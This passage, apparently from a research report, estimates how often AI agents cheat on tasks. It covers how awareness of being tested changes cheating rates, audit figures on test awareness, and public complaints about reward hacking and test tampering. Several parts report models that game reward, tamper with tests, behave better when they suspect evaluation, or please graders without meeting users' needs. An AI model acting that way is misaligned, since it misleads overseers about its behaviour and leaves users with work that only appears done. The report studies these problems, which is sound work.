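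The sentence made little difference to the older model but cut the newer one's cheating rate by about four-fifths. Fable 5.2 may cheat in more than 34% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that it recognised the test in half of the runs without the sentence and cheated in 7% of those. To reach 34% overall, it would have to cheat in 61% of the rest, since (7 + 61)/2 = 34. In that hypothetical case, Fable 5.2 would be no better than Fable 5.1 when it didn't recognise the test, and the whole improvement between the two versions would come from recognising it.

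Another possible explanation for the results is that a sentence about measuring behaviour implies that behaviour matters, and so works partly as an instruction not to cheat. The work took only a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that its models are becoming more aware of being tested. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 covers an automated audit in which judges scored how far signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to something it chose to do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. The judges found such a connection in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). But cheema objects that the card gives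 little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The 43% figure therefore can't be used to correct an exploit rate.

METR suggests that a model that knows it is being tested might cheat more rather than less if it treats the task as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome.

### Exploits in ordinary use

Data from ordinary use are much weaker. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, mostly from software developers' forums and similar sites. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories and labelled 217 (6.0%) as reward hacking and 45 (1.2%) as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports. The 6.0% is a share of complaints, not of tasks, so it would fall if people complained more about other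 problems. As with the older collections of documented cases, calculating an exploit rate would require the number of tasks people gave to agents and an estimate of how many exploits nobody noticed.

Users' impressions do not always match the test results. Mowshowitz, a commentator who follows new models closely, warns in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) of "various forms of reward hacking" by GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the 0.8% rate in Gray Swan's test. He also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Both findings can be right, because work can please a grader without quite meeting the user's wishes and still involve none of the actions that Gray Swan counts.
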